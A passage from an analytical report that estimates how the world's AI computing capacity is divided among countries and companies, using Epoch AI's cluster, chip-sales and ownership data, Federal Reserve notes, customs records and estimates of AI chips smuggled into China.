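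The planned figures are also very rough. For most of these sites, Epoch AI started from the announced power capacity and assumed that chips would keep getting more efficient. The estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus assumes about six times as much calculation per watt as Colossus achieved in 2025. The figures count some capacity twice, because the dataset describes Stargate UAE as part of the 5-gigawatt campus.

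TRG's own numbers should have raised doubts. It credits the UAE with computing capacity equal to 23.1 million H100s from about 188,000 AI chips. That would make each chip worth 123 H100s, but the dataset counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. The total is also more than 100 times the size of Colossus, the largest cluster then running, and well above the researchers' estimate of all the AI chips made by the end of 2024.

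The Federal Reserve's monthly figures, which separate existing clusters from planned ones, allow a better estimate of what the UAE had. In July 2025, all existing clusters outside the United States, China and the European Union totaled 197 exaFLOP/s, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. The UAE's clusters in the dataset can't have exceeded that, so the ranking overstated their capacity at least 100-fold. China had 359 exaFLOP/s, or about 363,000 H100-equivalents, and ranked second.

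TRG used 746 entries, compared with 470 in the original analysis. Epoch AI recommends a filtered download that leaves out unlikely rumours, possible duplicates and sites that may not be single clusters. This filter should exclude the large UAE, Saudi and South Korean sites and the Meta rumour. It would keep the French and Indian sites, so users still have to remove planned sites themselves.

### The Federal Reserve's figures

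Two notes by Federal Reserve economists use the dataset more carefully, but their figures for the American and Chinese shares are inconsistent. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, wrote that the United States controlled 74% of high-end AI compute and China 14%. "Controlled" is a little misleading, since the dataset assigns clusters by location. The numbers behind the note's chart, in the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025), add up to different shares. The chart data for the second note, from February 2026, give a third pair of shares for the same month.

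| Figures for July 2025 | United States | China | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of Haag's note | 74% | 14% | 88% |
| Chart data for Haag's note | 64.0% | 20.5% | 84.5% |
| Chart data for the 2026 note | 68.6% | 17.6% | 86.2% |

The two sets of chart data differ mainly because the later one has about 280 exaFLOP/s more in the United States, probably from a cluster that Epoch AI added in the meantime. The gap between Haag's text and chart is harder to explain, but filtering is the likely reason. In the chart data for March 2025, China has 359 exaFLOP/s, nearly twice the 190 in the original survey, while the United States has only 23% more than in the survey. The choice of which entries to keep can apparently, by itself, change China's share by about six percentage points.

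In Haag's chart data, the United States, China, Germany, Japan and France together had 88% of the capacity, far above 71%. The true top five may have had slightly more, since the data combine many countries under "other".

The second note, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), describes the Chinese figures as "lower-bound estimates" because they include only verified systems and information about Chinese computing is scarce. Haag had already called the data on China's high-end capacity unreliable and warned that smuggled chips might lead to underestimates.

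The monthly data support this caution. China's total stays at 359 exaFLOP/s from February to July 2025, while the American total grows by a quarter. The survey probably missed new Chinese clusters, since Chinese companies are unlikely to have stopped building for five months. If so, part of the fall in China's share over those months is an artefact of missing data.

Although the figure for China's capacity is a minimum, China's true share could be lower than the published one, because the dataset also omits most American clusters and may miss a larger fraction of them than of Chinese clusters. De Soyres and colleagues chart planned capacity separately from existing capacity, and leave China out of the planned chart because they have too little information about its projects.

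### Updates since 2025

Epoch AI renamed its "AI Supercomputers" dataset "GPU Clusters" in 2025 because many of the clusters do work unrelated to AI. The *GPU Clusters* page now marks the dataset as deprecated and links to a newer database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the new database takes a different approach, using satellite images and estimates of the computing capacity at each large site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page was last updated on 13 March 2026.

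The old dataset's page still gives its coverage as of March 2025, and the 75% and 15% shares date from that spring, so both are old for such a fast-growing stock. In the Federal Reserve's chart data, existing and planned American clusters total about 1,420 exaFLOP/s for July 2025 and 9,972 for December 2026. If owners completed only half of the planned increase, the American clusters that the survey counted in spring 2025 would make up about a sixth of the American total by the end of 2026.

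## Chip sales and who owns the chips

Estimates based on chip sales include chips in clusters that nobody has written about, which surveys of clusters miss. A handful of companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of them report revenue to shareholders, so an analyst who knows roughly what the chips cost can estimate how many the companies sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public dataset of such estimates, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and later for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's companion dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, divides the chips among the companies that bought them.

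### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's figures matter most, since its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Each quarter it reports its revenue from data centre products, split into computing and networking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset explains the next steps. Epoch AI takes the computing part, removes a few per cent for software and cloud services, and uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to divide the rest among chip models. The conversion for each model is

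$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{revenue from the model}}{\text{price per chip}} \times \frac{\text{speed of the chip}}{\text{speed of an H100}}$$

Both speeds are peaks at 8-bit precision.

Take Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Nvidia had 11 billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price at 33,000 to 42,000 dollars per chip, with 37,000 as the central figure, and counts each chip as 2.53 H100s. This gives

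$$\frac{11{,}000{,}000{,}000}{37{,}000} \approx 297{,}000 \text{ chips}, \qquad 297{,}000 \times 2.53 \approx 750{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

At 42,000 dollars per chip the result is about 660,000, and at 33,000 dollars it is about 840,000.

In the example, 65 of the quarter's 91 days fell in 2024, so at a constant rate of sales, about 212,000 of the chips would have been sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024. This is close to Epoch AI's published estimate of 201,000 chips for that quarter, or 508,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 434,000 to 593,000. The intervals for most other chips are wider, about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

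A second check comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100-equivalents, Huang's numbers come to 11.6 million and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, so the model may be about 8% too low. Any missing chips would be outside China, so counting them would slightly reduce China's share.

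### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

The other companies disclose less. Google buys its tensor processing units (TPUs) from the chip designer Broadcom, which had about 20 billion dollars of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Custom processors made up roughly 65% of that, and Google probably paid for about 12 billion dollars' worth. Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and applying Broadcom's estimated profit margin of about 60%. This gives about 12,000 dollars for the TPU v7, which entered production in 2025.

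Google pays Broadcom about $5,200 per H100-equivalent for the TPU v7, which has 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100. Nvidia's customers pay about $14,600 per H100-equivalent for Blackwell chips. The TPU price excludes Google's design costs, but the gap is still large enough to make spending a poor measure of a company's computing power.

Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million by the end of 2025, based on satellite images of data centres and company statements about them. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed a figure of just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the resulting cut of about 740,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the total for all the Huawei chips in the dataset for 2024 and 2025. An earlier revision had raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. Revisions this large show how rough the estimates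 are for every seller except Nvidia.

AMD disclosed that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than 5 billion dollars in 2024, but it rarely reports their revenue separately from that of its other data centre products. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits that revenue by quarter and chip model, then divides by the price per chip, such as 10,000 to 15,000 dollars for the main model, to estimate how many were sold.

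For Huawei, You and colleagues relied on other analysts' counts of its Ascend chips. Their best estimate for 2025 is 600,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B, together worth about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, or about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 chips, worth at most about 150,000 H100-equivalents, but You and colleagues suspect that it counted only chips made entirely in China.

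### A world total of about 20 million

Epoch AI's estimates from late January 2026 add up as follows.

| Seller | H100-equivalents sold since 2022 (millions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 18.1 | 100% |

The Amazon figure still includes the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI later removed. The estimates also stop in September 2025 for AMD, late October for Nvidia and early November for Google. Removing the extra Trainium2 chips and extending the three companies' sales to 31 December at their latest rate gives 19.9 million.

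This agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. A lower world total also in circulation, "more than 15 million", comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the sales dataset.

On these estimates, sellers delivered about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, so the total will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (sales data updated 24 November 2026), the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, they would add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to around 53 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but the available sales figures are consistent with it. Broadcom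 shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as many as in the first ten months of 2025.

### How the chips get an owner

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its customers, but it has often said that large cloud companies or hyperscalers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset uses analysts' estimates to divide this among companies. Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, for example, put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or about 21% of its data centre revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI uses about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

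Epoch AI uses capital spending to check its estimates for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Analysts had put Meta at 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment, which is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI hardware. Epoch AI therefore raised the figure to 13%.

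Shares of revenue also understate how many chips the largest buyers get, because they pay less per chip. If hyperscalers buy half the chips at a discount $d$, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - 0.5d}{1 - d}$$

For discounts of 5 to 10%, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

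Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns all Huawei chips, and the models that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, to Chinese companies. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, it uses the chip counts and power capacity that the company reports. For xAI, it uses estimates of the chips in the company's data centres. The approximate result for the end of 2025 is as follows.

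| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of the world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five American hyperscalers | 14 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | just over 5% |
| All others | 3.3 | about 17% |

The hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves account for about 25 of the 71 percentage points.

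### Five companies, not five countries

Five American hyperscalers own 71% of AI chip capacity, measured by the chips' rated speed. This figure is unrelated to the top five countries' 71% share, which appears to come from the TOP500's count of machines.

According to the ownership data, the American share is at least 78%, counting only the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. Adding Chinese companies brings the combined share of the United States and China to at least 83%. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 17% includes many smaller American companies.

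The combined share of the United States and China can't be much above 94%. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a loose label for projects to build AI capacity in countries other than the United States, and names customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If those customers received 15% of the computing power that Nvidia sold in 2025, they own about 6% of the world total. The combined share of the United States and China would then be roughly 83 to 94%, far above 53%. A similar estimate isn't possible for the top five countries, because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining owners.

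These shares count chips by who owns them. American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad, so the share hosted in the United States is likely to be lower. The owners also do not use all the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The hyperscalers' share could fall without any change in the American share. Anthropic, which used to rent nearly all its computing power, has ordered TPUs of its own, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that a 1-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic was under way. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt powers about 600,000 TPU v7 chips, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. That is more than it estimates all Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.

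### What makes up the Chinese 5%

Nvidia has officially sold about 400,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese customers since 2022, and Huawei's chips add about 710,000. AMD's sales to China were small, at $390 million in 2025. The total of about 1.1 million is 5.5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. This excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which cloud companies own. Counting smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9%, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

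China's share is nearly three times as large when measured by the number of chips instead of computing power. Chinese customers bought about 3 million of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the dataset, or 15%. But half of the chips they bought were H20s, a model that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, and each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

Much of the gap between this 5% and China's 15% in the survey of clusters comes from differences in unit and date. The 15% is a share of 16-bit speed in March 2025. In H100-equivalents, China had 11% of the 1.01 million in the survey's American, Chinese and European Union clusters, and including clusters elsewhere would lower that share a little. The sales estimates put Chinese companies' share at about 7% in the same month. The remaining difference could come from smuggled chips, which a survey of clusters can include, or from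 better coverage of Chinese clusters than of American ones.

Chip sellers had delivered about 9.3 million H100-equivalents by March 2025. The survey includes 1.01 million, about 11% of that total, which is within its own coverage estimate of 10 to 20%.

The share of computing capacity that China owns fell during 2025 because American companies bought large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips while Nvidia's official exports to China stopped. It may have fallen further in 2026, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, down from about 6% in 2025 on the figures above. Nvidia has received American licences to export its H200 chip to China, and those exports would tend to raise China's share.

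### Chips sold and chips running

The dataset counts a chip when the seller delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers. It can take weeks or months more to install the chip in a working data centre. This delay matters because about a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents were delivered in the last three months of 2025. If every chip took three months to start running, about 16 million would have been running at the end of the year. China's share of the running chips would be higher than its share of delivered chips, at about 6%, because its chips are older on average.

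Retired chips have a smaller effect. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but chips sold before 2024 make up only about 8% of the total. If all of those had been scrapped, China's share would be about 5% instead of 5.5%.

The ownership dataset also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. It omits chips from Cambricon, a Chinese designer that Epoch AI has since added to the sales dataset. Including these chips would raise both the American and the Chinese totals. Epoch AI believes the sellers it covers supply the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, so adding the missing chips should not change the shares much.

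The speed of Huawei's chips is a more serious uncertainty, because they provide nearly two-thirds of the Chinese total. The Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit speed, so You and colleagues assumed that it is twice the 16-bit speed. If the chip runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, China's share drops to about 4.4%. Epoch AI also warns that Huawei's rated speeds may not reflect real performance. If all Huawei chips did half as much useful work for their rated speed as other companies' chips do, Chinese companies would own a little under 4% of the world total.

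## Customs records and smuggled chips

Sales figures identify the buyer of a chip but not the country where it ends up. Customs records can help show where chips go. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (packaging joins a finished processor to its memory in a single part), according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). So almost every such chip has to leave Taiwan through customs, where officials record the value and destination of the goods.

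In October 2026, Epoch AI published the AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database that combines customs records with estimates of domestic chip production. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### From customs codes to computing power

A calculation of this kind has the following form for a country $c$:

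$$C_c = \frac{M_c - X_c}{p_c}\,h_c + D_c$$

Here $M_c$ is the value of the AI hardware the country imports, and $X_c$ is the value it sends on to other countries. Dividing by $p_c$, the average price per chip, gives a number of chips, and $h_c$ converts that number to H100-equivalents. $D_c$ is the computing power of the chips the country makes and keeps.

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes, none of which covers AI chips alone. De Soyres and colleagues add up the value of imports under three codes: 8471.50 for processing units such as complete servers, 8471.80 for other computer units such as the baseboards that hold a server's AI chips, and 8473.30 for parts such as graphics cards.

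The United States has a narrower, ten-digit code for graphics processors, but American imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest, probably because most of the chips arrive inside servers or on cards. Officials also disagree about how to use the wider codes. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan both recorded roughly 13 billion dollars of trade with each other under the three codes combined, but the Americans put most of it under 8471.50, while the Taiwanese put more under the other two. Adding up the codes removes much of this disagreement, but the total includes a lot of ordinary hardware.

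A rough check suggests that AI chips account for less than half of the trade under the three codes, which came to more than 272 billion dollars worldwide in the first half of 2025. Sales estimates suggest that sellers delivered about 5 million H100-equivalents in those six months. Even at 25,000 dollars each, they would be worth only about 125 billion dollars. The rest must be ordinary servers and parts, the other components of AI servers, or goods that crossed two borders and were counted twice.

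Estimating the number of chips from the value of trade also introduces errors, because chip prices differ. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, or about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, the $13 billion of trade between Taiwan and the United States in July 2025 would amount to about 385,000 chips. But Google pays only about $12,000 for its newest TPU, so a shipment of TPUs holds nearly three times as many chips as an Nvidia shipment of the same value. Applying Nvidia's prices to all shipments would therefore undercount American chip imports in particular.

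Re-exports matter most for countries that assemble hardware or pass it on. De Soyres and colleagues found that Mexico's imports of AI hardware had grown quickly, much of it from Taiwan, but Mexican factories mostly assemble the goods into products for the American market. An estimate that did not subtract $X_c$ would count chips running in Texas or Virginia as Mexico's.

The subtraction is hard because countries record trade differently. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that Taiwan's customs service records the country to which it ships goods, while China's records the country of origin. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. An analyst with only the Taiwanese records would place the server in Malaysia, and one who added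 the two sets of records would count it twice. This difference is a large part of why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does.

Converting chips to computing power also requires information from outside the customs records, because customs codes don't distinguish between Nvidia models. A server with eight of the slowed-down H20 chips counts as 1.2 H100-equivalents, while one with eight Blackwell chips counts as about 20. Analysts have to infer the mix of models from the value per server or from what Nvidia was selling at the time.

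China's own production has to be added separately, because a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer never crosses a border. A count without it would miss more than half of China's officially acquired capacity. When Epoch AI launched its ownership data, it noted that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

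### The American and Chinese shares

The United States and China together account for about 82% of the computing power in the imports database, compared with 53% in the widely quoted claim. The claim's five-country share of 71% can't be right either, because the two leaders alone exceed it. If twenty other countries split the remaining 18% equally, the top five would hold about 85%, and if three of them had nearly all of it, the top five would hold close to 100%. AI hardware outside the two leaders is unlikely to be spread evenly, so the true figure is probably above 85%.

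In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78%, according to 何. That is a flow, and it exceeds the claimed share of the top five countries by itself. It also makes it possible to work out roughly what the American share was before 2026. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at the growth rate of recent years they would have added about 11 million by the middle of 2026. If the 72% covers the whole period to that date, the American share at the end of 2025 was

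$$\frac{0.72 \times 31 - 0.78 \times 11}{20} \approx 69\%$$

By the sales estimates, American companies owned at least 78% of the world's AI chips at that time. A gap of nine points or more is about what one would expect, because these companies build some of their data centres abroad. Imports track where chips go, so they are closer to measuring the share of chips located in a country than the share its companies own, although a chip can move again after it clears customs.

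China has about 18% of the chips in the database but only 10% of the computing power. If the other countries have 82% of the chips and 90% of the computing power, then the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

$$\frac{10/18}{90/82} \approx 0.51$$

何 attributes this to China's reliance on slower models and to export controls. The H20s, about half of China's official purchases, lower the average most. Huawei's chips are better, and on the best estimate its 800,000 chips from 2025 average about two-thirds of an H100 each. But customers elsewhere bought the much faster Blackwells that year.

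### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Since October 2022, American rules have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

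Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so researchers can estimate the quantity of smuggled chips at either point. Epoch AI calls these the diversion and resale estimates.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

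Neither allegation establishes how many chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, though other passages suggest that most of the rest followed. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. It then divides the result by the fraction of smuggling it thinks has been uncovered, 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%.

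The calculation is simple enough to approximate by hand. Taking the midpoint for both big cases gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents from Supermicro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from everyone else, or 191,000 in total. The estimate is then

$$\frac{191{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000$$

The estimate is 191,000 with a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million with a rate of 10%. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws every uncertain number at random thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI drew partly on studies of tax evasion, where investigators catch about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. It is not known whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders.

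Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made the same point in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He said it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling stays hidden. The true total is twice the known one if 50% is hidden, and ten times as large if 90% is.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The method comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, with 204 to 12,000 chips each. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips in total.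 Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its published estimate for 2024, which combines both methods, is 169,000.

The number of sellers is even less certain for 2025, and Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much bigger sellers from April to July, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, about $400 million of it through a single company. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

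The combined median of 660,000 is higher than the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, and both have a long tail of very high values, which raises the median of the averages.

The two medians are close, but the methods aren't fully independent. Five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence. Supermicro's servers were also popular on the black market that the Financial Times described, so some of the same chips could be counted in both the newspaper's $1 billion and the indictment's $2.5 billion. Both methods also depend on what reporters and prosecutors managed to find.

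Other estimates are lower, mostly because they assume slower chips.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval (H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

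An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the CNAS figure. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips but 54% higher by computing power. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, and both the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report contain some evidence for this.

Nvidia disagrees with all of this and calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is arguably true for Nvidia's own business, since the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 5% of what it had sold by the end of 2025, but they are a large part of China's supply.

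### The Malaysian gap

Trade records are a partly separate check. If two countries record the same trade, the exporter's figure should roughly match the importer's. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

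Two of the smuggling cases involve H100s at about 25,000 dollars each, and the missing Megaspeed hardware, mostly Blackwells, works out at about 15,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the gap of 3.2 billion dollars would equal about 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents if it consisted entirely of AI servers. That is a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

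Some of the gap probably has an innocent explanation, because the server codes also cover ordinary machines and trading partners' figures often disagree, as those for the United States and Taiwan do. But a sixfold difference is large, and smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has to deceive the authorities in Malaysia, which has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025 (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). The smuggler has less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because China does not prohibit the sale of these chips.

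The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers with advanced AI chips that customs officers found in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork listed them as ordinary computer components. If the shipment had left, Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded it as server exports.

The gap may also leave out many servers shipped through Malaysia. If Chinese customs officers apply the country-of-origin rule consistently, they record a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan. The 3.8 billion dollars would then include only servers that the officers treat as Malaysian.

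Malaysia imported enough hardware to supply more. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts the country's GPU imports at 6.45 billion dollars in the first four months of 2025, compared with 4.88 billion in all of 2024. At the same prices as before, the four months of imports would come to between 260,000 and 420,000 H100-equivalents, although some of the goods were probably ordinary computers. Malaysia was also building large data centres, so the import figures alone don't show how much hardware later left the country. This uncertainty affects Malaysia's share of world capacity more than China's.

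Evidence about individual shipments covers only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy some 500 H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, since it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

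### Correcting China's share

The ownership estimates credit Chinese companies with just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, without smuggled chips. Adding those chips raises China's total but not the world total, because Nvidia's sales figures already include them. Another owner's total has to fall by the same amount. Starting from a round 5%, or 1 million H100-equivalents, the correction is

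$$S_{\text{China}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 + s}{20{,}000{,}000}$$

where $s$ is the number of smuggled H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Smuggled | China's total | China's share of the world | Smuggled part of China's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.00 million | 5% | 0% |
| Low | 290,000 | 1.29 million | about 6.5% | 22% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.66 million | about 8% | 40% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 2.60 million | 13% | 62% |

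Starting from the more exact figure of 1.1 million gives 7%, 9% and 13.5% instead. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling.

Most of the smuggled chips should be subtracted from the holdings of smaller owners outside the United States and China, such as cloud companies in Southeast Asia. The ownership estimates group these companies with all other owners, who together hold 17% of the world total. With the median estimate for smuggling, that share shrinks to about 13%, and the minimum for the combined American and Chinese share rises from 83% to about 86%. But Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips. Any chips that came from American companies' stocks move from the American share to the Chinese share and leave the combined share unchanged.

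Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it describes as roughly a third of China's total computing power. This raises China's share of the world total by only three percentage points because it is 3.3% of the world's 20 million. It is 40% of the 1.66 million in the table, but Epoch AI starts from a slightly higher figure for China. It says that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a total of up to 1.2 million without smuggling. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to as much as 1.86 million, of which they are 35%.

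This correction applies to the 5% from the ownership estimates. The 10% from the imports database probably includes many smuggled chips already, because Chinese customs records can capture chips that left Malaysia under a false description. Adding the 660,000 to it would therefore count many of them twice. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Chinese customers officially bought about 3 million of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is another 466,000 chips. Together they make up 17% of the chips and, with the 1.1 million starting point, 9% of the computing power, compared with 18% and 10% in the imports database. The dates differ by some months, and the database may include Chinese chipmakers that the ownership estimates omit, so the agreement could be partly luck.

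Counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise the non-official share further. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) writes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Smuggling seems to have grown in 2026. Using that year's public trade statistics, Nanos and colleagues identify at least $11 billion worth of AI servers that they believe reached China despite the controls. They infer this from the price, because servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, $11 billion would buy about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years combined.

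SemiAnalysis's total for all years is more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to up to 1.5 million GPUs, assuming one kilowatt per chip. A server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kilowatts, and at that rate the figure is closer to 1.2 million. Epoch AI's median plus the 700,000 for 2026 is similar, at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But if many of the chips in SemiAnalysis's total are Blackwells, they would be worth considerably more than 1.2 million H100s. The total is hard to check because SemiAnalysis sells most of the underlying data.

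Even 1.4 million would be less than 3% of the world total, which should reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. Smuggling on that scale would not keep pace with Google's or Microsoft's purchases, and would add no more to China's share of world capacity than smuggling did in 2025.

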